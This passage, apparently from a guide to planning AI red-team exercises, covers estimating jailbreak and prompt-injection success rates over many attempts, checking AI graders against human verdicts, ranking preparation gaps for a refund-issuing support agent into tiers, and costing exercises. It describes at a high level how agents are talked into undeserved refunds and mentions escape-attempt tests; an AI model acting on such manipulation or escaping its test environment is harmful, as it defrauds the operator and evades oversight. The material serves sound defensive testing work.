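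The exponent α comes from the pattern of successes in the smaller test, and a higher α means the success rate grows faster with more attempts. For example, if 40% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts about 70% within 1,000. In the researchers' experiments, predictions from 100 attempts to 1,000 were wrong by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks could also change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the 15th.

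*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes this kind of prediction, arguing that success rates don't follow such a clean curve. A company can reasonably use the formula to decide whether a larger test is likely to be informative, but it shouldn't approve a release based on a predicted rate.

The most relevant number of attempts is the number a real attacker would get. If the email assistant blocks a sender after five suspicious messages, the success rate within five attempts is the relevant one, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts. The report should always state how many attempts each success rate covers. For instance, Gray Swan's published rates for prompt injection are for success within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

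### Checking the grader against human judgement

A grader that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the violations it reports. Suppose an exercise produces 10,000 outputs, and 100 of them (1%) are true violations. The grader catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other outputs, so it flags 90 true violations and 198 harmless outputs (2% of 9,900). Only 90 of the 288 flags, or 31%, are right. The reported violation rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

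Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relationship:

expected reported rate = (catch rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

A team that knows the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate can work out the true violation rate from the number of flags. However, when violations are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the false-alarm rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same 288 flags would imply a true rate of about 0.4% instead of 1%. The grader's errors can also differ between systems. In one of the researchers' examples, a grader is 80% accurate on two systems that both fail half the time, yet it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

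The team can learn these error rates only by comparing the grader's verdicts with human verdicts before the exercise, as the measurement criterion requires. The sample should come from attacks similar to those in the exercise and include plenty of violations. If the grader catches 18 out of only 20 violations, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. When the human judges disagree with each other, the definition of a violation probably needs another borderline example.

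People should also check the flags from the exercise itself. Reviewing 288 outputs at a minute each takes less than five hours and removes the false alarms. Missed violations are harder to find. If people read 300 of the 9,712 unflagged outputs and find no violations, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the violation rate among unflagged outputs, which still allows for about 97 missed violations.

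Graders have given very different results in published tests. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A grader that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success recorded a success rate of 96.0%, while one that looked for specific, convincing answers recorded 2.7%. The researchers reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

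AI graders can also fail badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four AI graders with 6,642 human verdicts on the outputs of attacked models. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. Combining their verdicts didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. The sample was unusually difficult, since it contained only outputs that another automated grader had flagged. People considered 5,205 of them harmless, so about 78% of those flags were wrong. The study can't show how many violations that first grader missed.

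Two other studies are more favourable. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that two newer AI models agreed with three human judges at least as well as the humans agreed with one another, on a balanced sample of 80 examples. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a grader on 270 responses and found that 94.4% of its flags were right. But the study's counts imply that about 195 of those responses were violations, and that the grader wrongly flagged 10 of the 75 or so harmless ones. If the grader had the same error rates on 10,000 outputs and only 1% were violations, about 6% of its flags would be right. A company therefore can't rely on a published accuracy figure unless violations are about as common in its own exercise as they were in the study.

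The reliability of AI graders also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Where possible, the team should avoid this problem by testing for something that ordinary software can detect, such as customer records arriving in the wrong mailbox.

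### What a result can and cannot show

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible, which doesn't require a success rate, but other claims need more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The assistant can leak a customer's record | One recorded leak that a person has confirmed |
| This attack works in about 3% of attempts | Many attempts under fixed conditions, and a grader that people have checked |
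| The repair reduced the leaks | The same attacks, number of attempts and grader before and after, and a difference too large to be chance |
| This assistant resists attack better than a rival's | Equal effort to adapt attacks to each assistant, and a check of the grader on both |
| The assistant is safe | More than an exercise can usually provide |

A claim that a system is safe covers attacks nobody has tried yet, including those invented after launch. In the Gray Swan competition, participants broke every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse wasn't true. A company that borrows its attacks from tests of a weaker model could therefore get a clean result that is only weak evidence that its own model is safe.

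A more defensible conclusion might be that the red team made 3,000 attempts on a particular version of the assistant, using a stated set of attacks, and found no leaks. If the grader was reliable and the attempts were independent, the leak rate for that mix of attacks is probably below 0.1%. Whoever decides on the launch can then ask how much damage an untested attack could do, and perhaps limit the assistant to opening one customer's record at a time.

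## Ranking gaps into priority tiers

A company planning its first exercise will probably lack several things it needs for a safe and informative test. It can't close all these gaps at once, so it has to decide which ones it must close before the first attack.

Take an invented company that is about to launch a customer-support agent. The agent chats with customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The company wants an exercise to show whether a customer can talk the agent into a refund they aren't owed, and how often this works. Its preparations have eight gaps:

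- A: The test environment has no network isolation, so the agent could reach the live payment system.
- B: Nobody has approved the exercise in writing, and there is no rule for stopping it.
- C: The company doesn't save full transcripts of what the agent writes and does.
- D: The company hasn't defined a violation or compared its grader's verdicts with human ones.
- E: No engineer has time set aside for repairs, and nobody has agreed to hold back the launch.
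- F: Only one tester has any training in attacking language models.
- G: The team has no automated attack tool.
- H: The testers have no psychological support.

### Severity, likelihood, urgency and priority

People who call a gap "critical" may mean any of four things. *Severity* is how bad the consequence would be. *Likelihood* is the chance that it will happen. *Urgency* is how soon the company must act for the repair to help. *Priority* is the gap's place in the order of work, which depends on the other three and on what the company is trying to find out.

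A gap can rate high on urgency and low on severity. Missing transcripts injure nobody, so their severity looks low, but they are urgent because nobody can recover a conversation that the system never saved. The reverse might be true of a flaw in a feature that the company won't switch on until next year. If the flaw could leak every customer's address, it would be severe, but the company would have plenty of time to fix it.

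### Multiplying likelihood by impact

Many organisations rank risks by scoring each one from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplying the two scores. A risk that scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact gets 12, so it ranks above one that scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which gets 10.

Suppose the risk scoring 10 is a 5% chance of losing £10m, and the risk scoring 12 is a 30% chance of losing £100,000. Their expected losses are £500,000 and £30,000. The method ranks the first risk below the second, although its expected loss is almost 17 times as large.

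The scores put the losses in the right order but don't show how far apart they are. A £10m loss is 100 times a £100,000 loss, but its score of 5 is less than twice the smaller loss's score of 3. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them wouldn't help, since both risks add up to 7. If the company has estimates in pounds and percentages, it should multiply those, but if it doesn't, turning its guesses into scores won't produce them.

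### Cox's case against risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid that grades each combination of likelihood and impact, for example as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these grades often don't reflect an underlying numerical ranking. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) describes the belief that they do as widespread.

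A typical risk matrix can reliably compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, because it gives the same grade to very different risks. It can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which the matrix in a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards the wrong way round. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because choosing its category takes judgement.

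Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its rankings are less accurate than random ones, when severe risks are rare and mild ones common. For example, suppose each risk has a severity and a frequency between 0 and 1 that add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The matrix grades a risk as medium if either number is high, and low otherwise.

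Under these assumptions, a risk with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05, so its size is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium. A risk with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a size of 0.14, four times as large, yet the matrix rates it low. Every medium risk is smaller than 0.125 and every low risk is at least 0.125, so the matrix always ranks a medium risk above a larger low risk, whereas choosing at random would give the right order half the time.

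This pattern is probably common, because organisations have usually dealt with the hazards that were both severe and frequent. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested how much it matters in practice by building a matrix for 12 infections transmitted by blood transfusion, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The severe infections were much rarer than the mild ones, with a correlation of −0.81.

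The matrix still ranked the infections fairly well, since those it graded as medium all carried a larger calculated risk than those it graded as low. Risks within the low grade differed by a factor of 1,000, as Cox's argument would predict. But the researchers produced a ranking error only by adding invented data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

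The test was an easy one because it couldn't reveal any mistakes in judging severity. The researchers chose the severity of each infection themselves, in powers of ten, then used the same values both to place the infection in the matrix and to calculate its true risk.

Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices on different grounds, arguing that they keep a workshop on track and get people talking, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but says their mathematical analysis leaves out information that people bring to a matrix in practice.

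*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Matrices weren't always better than plain text at conveying risks. When a scale had unequal steps, labels that reflected this helped people understand it. A company that wants a matrix for its workshop should therefore label the axis "£100,000" and "£10m" rather than 3 and 5.

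### How current schemes rank findings

Some security teams' schemes rate findings without multiplying scores. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced one that assigns a rating to each combination of attack type and effect on an AI system. As of November 2024, prompt injection was rated Critical if it let an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It was rated Important if the user had to click on something first. If the attacker could only influence what the model wrote, Microsoft assessed the problem separately, under its responsible AI principles. Getting a model to reveal its developer's instructions was out of scope.

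The classification states a consequence for each rating, so a product team can see why a finding is Critical and debate the rating. But the categories suit a supplier with many users to protect. If a customer talks the hypothetical company's agent into an undeserved refund, the victim is the company itself. That finding fits the prompt-injection categories poorly, although it's the one the company cares about most.

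OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, does use numbers. Version 0.8 of its scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, came out in March 2026. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for how freely the agent can act:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

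An assessor calculates the factor sum by scoring the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten characteristics, such as its autonomy, access to tools and memory of earlier sessions. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or missing protection to 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

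In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The underlying flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum. The ten factors add up to 6.5 and the multiplier is 0.97, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. This brings the final score to 7.1, which counts as High. Strong protection would reduce it to 4.7, or Medium. In such cases, OWASP advises limiting what the agent can do, since patching the flaw alone would barely lower the risk. For a refund agent, that might mean capping the size of refunds.

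However, the scores tend to bunch at the top. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, seven are rated Critical and three High. This is partly because the examples are serious risks with no protection, but the formula also contributes. For example, two flaws with CVSS scores of 2 and 9 get final scores of 9.0 and 9.9 if each has factors that add up to 9, a multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. Both are Critical, and OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent. It also warns them not to average scores, because the steps between scores don't represent equal amounts of harm, but its formula adds up ten three-point ratings as if their steps were equal.

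Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, does without a score. Cert-IST's *SSVC* (2021) explains the difference: CVSS is a metric, while SSVC is a process that ends in a decision. In the version that CISA (2022) uses, an analyst answers questions about a software flaw:

- Are attackers exploiting it, or has anybody published a way to?
- Could attackers automate the attack?
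- Would it give them partial or total control?
- How badly would it affect essential services and people's well-being?

SSVC uses a decision tree to turn the answers into one of four outcomes. *Track* means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and *Track\** means the same but with closer monitoring. *Attend* means repairing it sooner, with supervisors involved. *Act* means repairing it as soon as possible, with the organisation's leaders involved as well. Only four of the 36 combinations of answers lead to Act, and in all four, attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A flaw that nobody has yet exploited gets Attend at most, even if it would let attackers take total control of an essential system.

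In June 2026, CISA used similar questions to set repair deadlines for US federal agencies. Its directive requires them to repair high-risk flaws quickly but lets them defer low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, the shortest deadline is three days, which applies when outsiders can reach the system, attackers are known to exploit the flaw and can automate the attack, and the attack gives them total control. The agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in. In its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt them.

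Ranking methods for AI are still changing. OWASP is working on a version of SSVC for AI agents, to use alongside its scores. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a common severity scale for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic is modelling the scale on CVSS and drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*.

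### What carries over to capability gaps

All these schemes rank weaknesses in a system, and some of their criteria don't apply to things an organisation lacks. Attackers don't exploit an unchecked grader, for example, so it has no attack maturity to rate. Likelihood also matters less, because a company with no transcripts already knows it has none. And the damage from a gap depends on which exercise the company runs next, while a weakness in the agent is the same in any exercise.

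CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre behind SSVC, advises users in *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* to leave SSVC's questions and their definitions unchanged. Its *SSVC* project page recommends adapting the outcomes instead. A company ranking its gaps needs different questions, so it shouldn't call the result SSVC, but it can still borrow the idea of assigning each gap an action rather than a number.

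Under the US directive, the deadline for fixing a flaw can change with the circumstances, for instance if the agency takes the affected system off the internet, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. A gap's priority should likewise change when the company changes the exercise.

It would be dangerous to copy how SSVC handles missing information. CISA's guide has no "unknown" answer, and analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. A similar assumption apparently left Anthropic's supposedly offline tests connected to the internet. A company that doesn't know whether its environment is isolated should treat it as connected until somebody has checked.

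### Three tiers

A *priority tier* is a class of gaps that have the same consequence for whether and how the exercise may run. The tiers below are a working rule for grading an organisation's gaps, not a published standard. OWASP uses tiers for agents, recommending that a committee classify each one as high, moderate or low risk to determine how much review and red teaming it needs before release. CISA's outcomes and deadlines apply to software flaws.

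- Tier 1: The exercise doesn't start until the company has closed the gap.
- Tier 2: The exercise starts, but with a smaller scope or without one of the claims that the company hoped to make.
- Tier 3: The exercise starts as planned, and the company closes the gap later, by an agreed date.

A gap belongs in tier 3 if running the exercise without fixing it would neither harm anyone nor make a result invalid. If it would cause harm or an invalid result, the gap belongs in tier 2 when the company could avoid the problem by testing less or claiming less and still answer the question the exercise is meant to answer. Otherwise, it belongs in tier 1.

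The invented company's gaps come out as follows.

| Gap | Tier | What would happen if the exercise ran as planned |
|---|---|---|
| A: no network isolation | 1 | The agent could pay real refunds or change real customers' orders |
| B: no written authority or stop rule | 1 | Testers could attack systems without valid permission, and a harmful run could continue while people argue about who may end it |
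| C: no full transcripts | 1 | Nobody could check a disputed result, or find out afterwards what the agent did |
| D: no violation definitions or grader check | 1 | The reported success rate would mean nothing, because nobody would know what it counted or how often the grader was wrong |
| E: no repair reserve | 1 | The company would learn how to cheat its agent out of money, then launch it unrepaired |
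| F: one trained tester | 2 | The team would miss kinds of attack that this person doesn't know, so the company tests fewer kinds and names them in the report |
| G: no automated attack tool | 2 | The team would make too few attempts to show that a failure is very rare, so the company drops that claim |
| H: no psychological support | 3 | Probably little, because the testers would mostly be arguing about refunds |

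A gap's tier doesn't depend on how hard it is to close. Signing an approval might take an afternoon and isolating a network much longer, but the exercise can't start until both are done. Difficulty matters later, when the company decides the order of work. The company also doesn't need to score the five tier 1 gaps against each other to decide whether to start, because it has to close all five first.

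For gap G, the tester could make enough attempts by hand to support a claimed failure rate below 1% under the 3/*n* rule, but hardly enough to support one below 0.1%. The company can still run the exercise, dropping the 0.1% claim and making the 1% claim instead.

Gap E's ranking is the most open to argument. E would move to tier 2 if someone with the power to delay the launch promised in writing to delay it until engineers had dealt with any serious findings. The company would lose the prospect of a quick repair, but it would no longer be likely to launch an agent it knows is unsafe.

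### How a gap can change tier

Suppose the exercise also has to cover customers who mention self-harm, because a support agent is bound to meet some. The testers would then spend much of their time writing and reading such messages. Some testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed changed jobs because they found disturbing material so distressing. Gap H would therefore move from tier 3 to tier 1, and support for testers would have to be in place before the first session.

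CISA's guide also counts psychological harm as an impact, alongside physical injury and financial ruin, but only when the harm is widespread and serious enough for people to need counselling. That threshold may suit an agency that considers effects on the public, but it would be a poor one for a red-team exercise, where the people at risk may be two or three testers and the company is responsible for each of them.

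Gap A can move down to tier 3 if the company disconnects the agent's tools and uses invented customers. The agent can then only write text, so the lack of network isolation gives it no way to do damage. The repair is due no later than the day somebody reconnects the tools. The company should check the disconnection by asking the agent for a refund and looking in the payment system's records.

A did not belong in tier 2 at the start, even though disconnecting the tools reduces the scope, because the company wants to know whether customers can get money out of the agent. Without its tools, the agent can promise an undeserved refund but can't pay one. The promise is weak evidence about payment, because the payment system might have refused the request. The text-only test is therefore a different exercise with its own list of tiers, though it may be well worth running while engineers build the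 isolated network.

The company should write a description of the exercise at the top of its list of gaps, and go through the list again whenever the description changes. Otherwise somebody might add self-harm to the scope in the final week and leave the testers' support in tier 3.

### The drift towards the top tier

One risk of using tiers is that every gap ends up in tier 1. People responsible for a gap have good reason to put it there, because urgent gaps attract money and nobody wants to have called a gap minor if it later causes harm. OWASP's examples are all rated High or Critical, and the invented company put five of its eight gaps in tier 1.

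A top tier can stay small if the criteria are strict. When CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of the flaws fell under the three-day deadline, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. CISA's figures predate the deadlines, and one agency may not be typical. A long list of mandatory repairs also doesn't ensure that the flaws get fixed. In 2025, organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws in that catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier.

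The best protection against drift is to require every tier 1 entry to name the harm or the invalid result that the gap would cause. "The agent could pay real refunds to strangers" meets this requirement, but "We wouldn't be following best practice" and "a mature red team would have this" do not. If the head of the red team wants the automated attack tool in tier 1 because the exercise "wouldn't be thorough" without it, the company can check whether leaving it out would make any sentence in the report false. It wouldn't, provided that the report states how many attempts the team made, so the tool stays in tier 2.

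The second question helps because people can imagine a harm from almost any gap. For example, the only trained tester might fall ill halfway through and leave the exercise unfinished. The company could then report what the tester had completed and treat the result as inconclusive, so F still belongs in tier 2. It also helps if the person who approves the exercise assigns the tiers, after hearing from the people requesting funding.

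Limiting the number of tier 1 gaps would be a mistake. If the invented company allowed only three, it would have to start the exercise with two of its five unrepaired, and one of those might be the agent's access to real payments. Having five serious gaps may only mean that the company has never prepared for a red-team exercise before.

Managers may also move gaps down the list under pressure, especially when a launch is close. A manager might respond to the unchecked grader by dropping the success rate from the report, and to the missing isolation by disconnecting the tools. Each change sounds reasonable on its own, but with both, somebody just chats with an agent that can't issue refunds, and the report contains no figures. The company would learn almost nothing about whether to let the agent handle money.

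## From a ranked list to a costed roadmap

The invented company can see from the tiers which gaps it must close before anybody attacks its refund agent, but not which to work on first. Five gaps are in tier 1, and some repairs have to wait for others. To turn the list into a plan, the company has to put the repairs in order, estimate what each will cost, and give each an owner and a date.

### Dependencies and the critical path

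Written authority (gap B) takes one week and comes first, because the signed rules state which systems the engineers may copy, record and disconnect. The engineers can then spend six weeks building an isolated network (A) while a colleague spends four weeks setting up full transcripts (C). Defining violations and checking the grader (D) takes three more weeks and has to follow C, because people need complete transcripts to judge before they can compare their verdicts with the grader's.

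| Repair | Duration | Must wait for | Earliest finish | Can slip by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: written authority | 1 week | Nothing | End of week 1 | 0 |
| A: isolated network | 6 weeks | B | End of week 7 | 1 week |
| C: full transcripts | 4 weeks | B | End of week 5 | 0 |
| D: violation definitions and grader check | 3 weeks | C | End of week 8 | 0 |

The exercise can therefore start after eight weeks at the earliest. The repair reserve (E), the remaining tier 1 gap, doesn't affect that date, because before the exercise it requires only a written agreement and blocked-out calendar time. The engineers do the reserved work after the attacks.

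The GAO, the audit arm of the US Congress, also publishes a guide to project schedules. One chapter, *Best Practice 6*, defines the *critical path* as the longest continuous sequence of activities in a schedule, which here is B, C and D. An activity's *float* is the time it can slip without delaying the end of the project. If C takes a week longer than planned, the exercise starts a week late. A has a week of float, so it can run a week over without delaying the exercise, but a second week would postpone the start.

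The GAO points out that an important activity isn't necessarily a critical one. Gap A could do the most damage, so managers will probably ask about it at every meeting, but the start date depends on saving transcripts, even though that sounds like routine record-keeping.

A forgotten dependency can make the whole schedule wrong. For example, the team might plan to collect its sample transcripts by running the agent in the isolated network. D would then have to wait for A as well as C, and the exercise couldn't start until the end of week 10. The company can avoid this by giving the agent a dummy refund tool, which records each request but pays nothing, and collecting the transcripts that way. According to the GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, an unreasonably large float can be a sign of a missing link between activities.

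The eight weeks also depend on having enough people. The four repairs need 80 person-days: 40 for A, 5 for B, 20 for C and 15 for D. If one engineer does them all, A and C can't run side by side, and the work takes 16 weeks.

The GAO's *Critical Path Management* advises moving people from activities that can slip to those that can't. But the company has only a week of float. If an engineer spends three days helping with transcripts instead of the network, and is equally useful on both, the exercise can start nearly three days earlier. If the engineer helps for a full week, the gain shrinks to about one day, because A now finishes last. The GAO therefore recommends recalculating the critical path after every progress update.

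### Smith's rule for independent repairs

The critical path is the right way to schedule the tier 1 repairs, because the exercise can't start until all of them are done. Finishing one early has little value on its own. Other repairs don't depend on each other and are useful as soon as they are finished, so the company can order them by *Smith's rule*, which puts the repair with the highest cost of delay per week of work first.

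Suppose one engineer has two independent repairs to do. Repair X takes four weeks and costs the company £8,000 for every week it remains unfinished. Repair Y takes one week and costs £3,000 for every week it remains unfinished. Y has the higher cost of delay per week of work, at £3,000 compared with £2,000 for X (8,000 ÷ 4), although X looks more urgent.

- With Y first, Y is finished after one week and X after five. The total cost of delay is 3,000 × 1 + 8,000 × 5 = £43,000.
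- With X first, X is finished after four weeks and Y after five. The total is 8,000 × 4 + 3,000 × 5 = £47,000.

Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, a collection of chapters from an unfinished textbook, include a short proof of the rule. Take any order of work in which repair *i* comes directly before repair *j*, and swap the two. Repair *j* now finishes earlier by the time *i* takes, and *i* finishes later by the time *j* takes. No other repair moves, because the pair still takes the same total time. If *w* is a repair's weekly cost of delay and *p* its duration, the swap saves money when

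*w*ⱼ × *p*ᵢ > *w*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ

which is the same as

*w*ⱼ ÷ *p*ⱼ > *w*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ

So whenever a repair with a lower ratio comes directly before one with a higher ratio, swapping them reduces the total cost. The total cost is therefore lowest when the repairs run from the highest ratio to the lowest. In the example, moving Y ahead of X saves £12,000 because Y finishes four weeks earlier, and costs £8,000 because X finishes one week later, for a net gain of £4,000. If every repair has the same weekly cost of delay, the rule puts the shortest repairs first.

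Dependencies can override the ratios. Suppose the engineer also has two one-week repairs, P and Q, and can't start Q until P is done. Delaying P costs only £1,000 a week, but delaying Q costs £9,000. An engineer who always picks the available repair with the highest ratio will do Y, X, P and then Q, at a total cost of £112,000. The most valuable repair, Q, is left until last because P has the lowest ratio and has to be done before it.

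Lenstra and Shmoys's solution is to treat P and Q as one compound job. Together they cost £10,000 a week and take two weeks, so their ratio is £5,000, which is higher than Y's. The engineer should do P, Q, Y and X in that order, which reduces the total to £84,000.

Joining jobs works for simple patterns such as chains. Paes Leme and Shmoys note in *A Simpler Primal-Dual Proof of Lawler's Algorithm* that finding the best order is NP-hard when the dependencies are more complicated, which means no known method is fast on every large case. For a company with eight repairs, a computer can try all 40,320 possible orders.

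Smith's rule also needs durations, which are usually guesses. Ayalon and Cohen (2026) proved in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* that if each job takes between one and α times its estimated duration, a single worker following the rule incurs at most √α times the lowest possible cost of delay. If jobs take up to four times as long as estimated, the cost is therefore at most double the minimum. No other fixed method can guarantee better from the same estimates. Bad estimates often add much less to the cost. For example, if Y really takes two weeks, X should have gone first, but starting with Y costs £54,000 instead of £50,000.

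The proof assumes that the company knows its costs of delay, which may be harder to estimate than the durations. If nobody can say whether a week's delay to a repair costs £1,000 or £20,000, the calculation won't determine the order of repairs.

A related rule applies to a series of checks that stops at the first failure, such as the acceptance tests for the test environment. Lenstra and Shmoys state that the way to spend the least time or money on average is to divide the amount each test takes by its chance of failing, and start with the lowest result. For example, an hour-long check of the internet connection with a 20% chance of failing scores 5, while a 24-hour escape attempt with a 30% chance scores 80. The company should check the connection first, even though the escape attempt is more likely to find a problem. The rule assumes that the tests' results are independent.

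### Ofcom's estimate of 143 person-days

In July 2024, Ofcom published an estimate that a first exercise takes 143 person-days. The estimate is for a fictional exercise on eating-disorder content, in which a large social media service used mostly by children is considering a chatbot that produces text and images. The red team writes some prompts by hand, then uses a language model to produce variations until it has 10,000.

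| Stage | Who works on it | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | AI specialist and harm specialist, 5 days each | 10 |
| Set the objectives and scope | AI specialist and harm specialist, 6 days each | 12 |
| Develop scenarios | Both specialists and one technologist, 7 days each | 21 |
| Run the attacks | AI specialist and ten technologists, 5 days each | 55 |
| Analyse the results | Both specialists and one technologist, 10 days each | 30 |
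| Write the report | Both specialists and one technologist, 5 days each | 15 |
| **Total** | **12 people** | **143** |

Running the attacks with automated tools takes only 38% of the time, so a budget that covers only a week of attacks would leave out most of the cost. The two specialists account for 71 of the 143 days. If the harm specialist is an outside expert who can spare one day a week, their 33 days of work will take most of a year.

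Ofcom left computing out of its cost estimate because it expected most services to reuse equipment they already had, at little extra cost. It put the minimum equipment at four A100 chips, a processor widely used for AI. It also left out repairs, since their cost depends on what the exercise finds. It expected later exercises to be cheaper as services gained experience.

The estimate is a useful checklist of the work involved, but a less reliable guide to the cost of testing an agent. The fictional chatbot can only produce text and images, so the team needs no dummy payment system, test logins or shutdown drill, and the graders judge content without having to check whether money was transferred. The estimate also gives a single figure for each stage, with no range and no record of a real exercise to compare it with.

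### Prices in 2025 and 2026

To compare person-days with a supplier's price, the company has to convert them into money. It can divide an employee's yearly cost, including taxes and overheads, by the number of days worked. For example, someone who costs $132,000 a year and works 220 days costs $600 a day. At that invented rate, Ofcom's exercise would cost about $86,000. The company should use its own payroll figures, with a separate rate for specialists, who may cost far more than the average engineer.

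AI red teaming by outside testers costs from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system, according to Forrester's 2025 article *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*. Forrester sells advice on choosing suppliers, and the article promotes its full report. TrustedSec, which sells conventional red teaming, gives a typical price for that service of $40,000 to $65,000 for two to four weeks, based on data from early 2025. Regulated industries often pay 15% to 25% more.

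The figures for individual testers' pay are older. Ofcom reports that OpenAI paid about 50 experts roughly $100 an hour to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and that each worked for 10 to 40 hours. Their time alone therefore cost roughly $50,000 to $200,000. In an earlier project, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour. Pay depends on the kind of tester the threat model requires, and an expert in biological weapons costs more than someone without specialist knowledge.

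**Bounties.** Prize money for testing agents is rising. Kahn's (2026) *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* reports that the contest relaunched in October 2026 offers $300,000, compared with $40,000 for an earlier competition. The prizes buy a lot of work. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges over nearly a year, or less than $10 a challenge. The engineer started for fun and enjoyed watching famous models fail. An unknown company probably can't rely on the same enthusiasm for testing its refund agent.

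Somebody also has to judge the entries. Participants in the $40,000 competition submitted 67,634 attacks. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 1,130 hours, or 150 working days, to judge them. A bounty is therefore cheap only if a program can detect which attacks succeeded.

**Tools.** *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) lists 16 tools, ten of which are open source. The open-source tools include Microsoft's PyRIT, Nvidia's garak and Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns and which is free for up to 10,000 test prompts a month. Only one of the six commercial suppliers publishes its prices, and its paid plans cost $149 and $1,499 a month. The larger plan costs about $18,000 a year, or 30 person-days at the invented rate. Even with a free tool, somebody has to connect it to the agent, write the attacks and check the grader.

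**Computing.** Ofcom's assumption that computing costs little may not hold for agents. Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* describes automated attacks that the consultancy ran on its own sales agent, and notes that each test triggers the agent's full AI workload. An agent may call a model many times before it decides on a refund, and the attacker and grader may also be models. If one attempt costs $0.40 in total, the 3,000 attempts needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% would cost $1,200, or two person-days. At the same rate, 300,000 attempts would cost $120,000, or 200 person-days. The company can estimate its own cost per attempt by running ten attempts and checking the bill.

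Financial firms subject to DORA's threat-led tests must run them at least every three years (ECB, *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, 2025). SureCloud, a compliance vendor, puts the cost at £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests. Spread over three years, £200,000 is about £67,000 a year. The refund company doesn't have to run such a test, but a bank that does should budget for it separately from its AI exercises.

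Nearly all these prices come from firms that sell testing or advice on it, and readers can't compare them with actual contracts. Ofcom found in 2024 that no firm published the full cost of running an exercise. A company can use the published ranges to spot an unusual quote, but not to work out what its own exercise should cost.

### Three-point estimates

A single figure for a repair hides how uncertain it is. A *three-point estimate* asks for the lowest plausible cost, the most likely cost and the highest plausible cost. A common formula combines them, giving the most likely figure four times the weight of the others:

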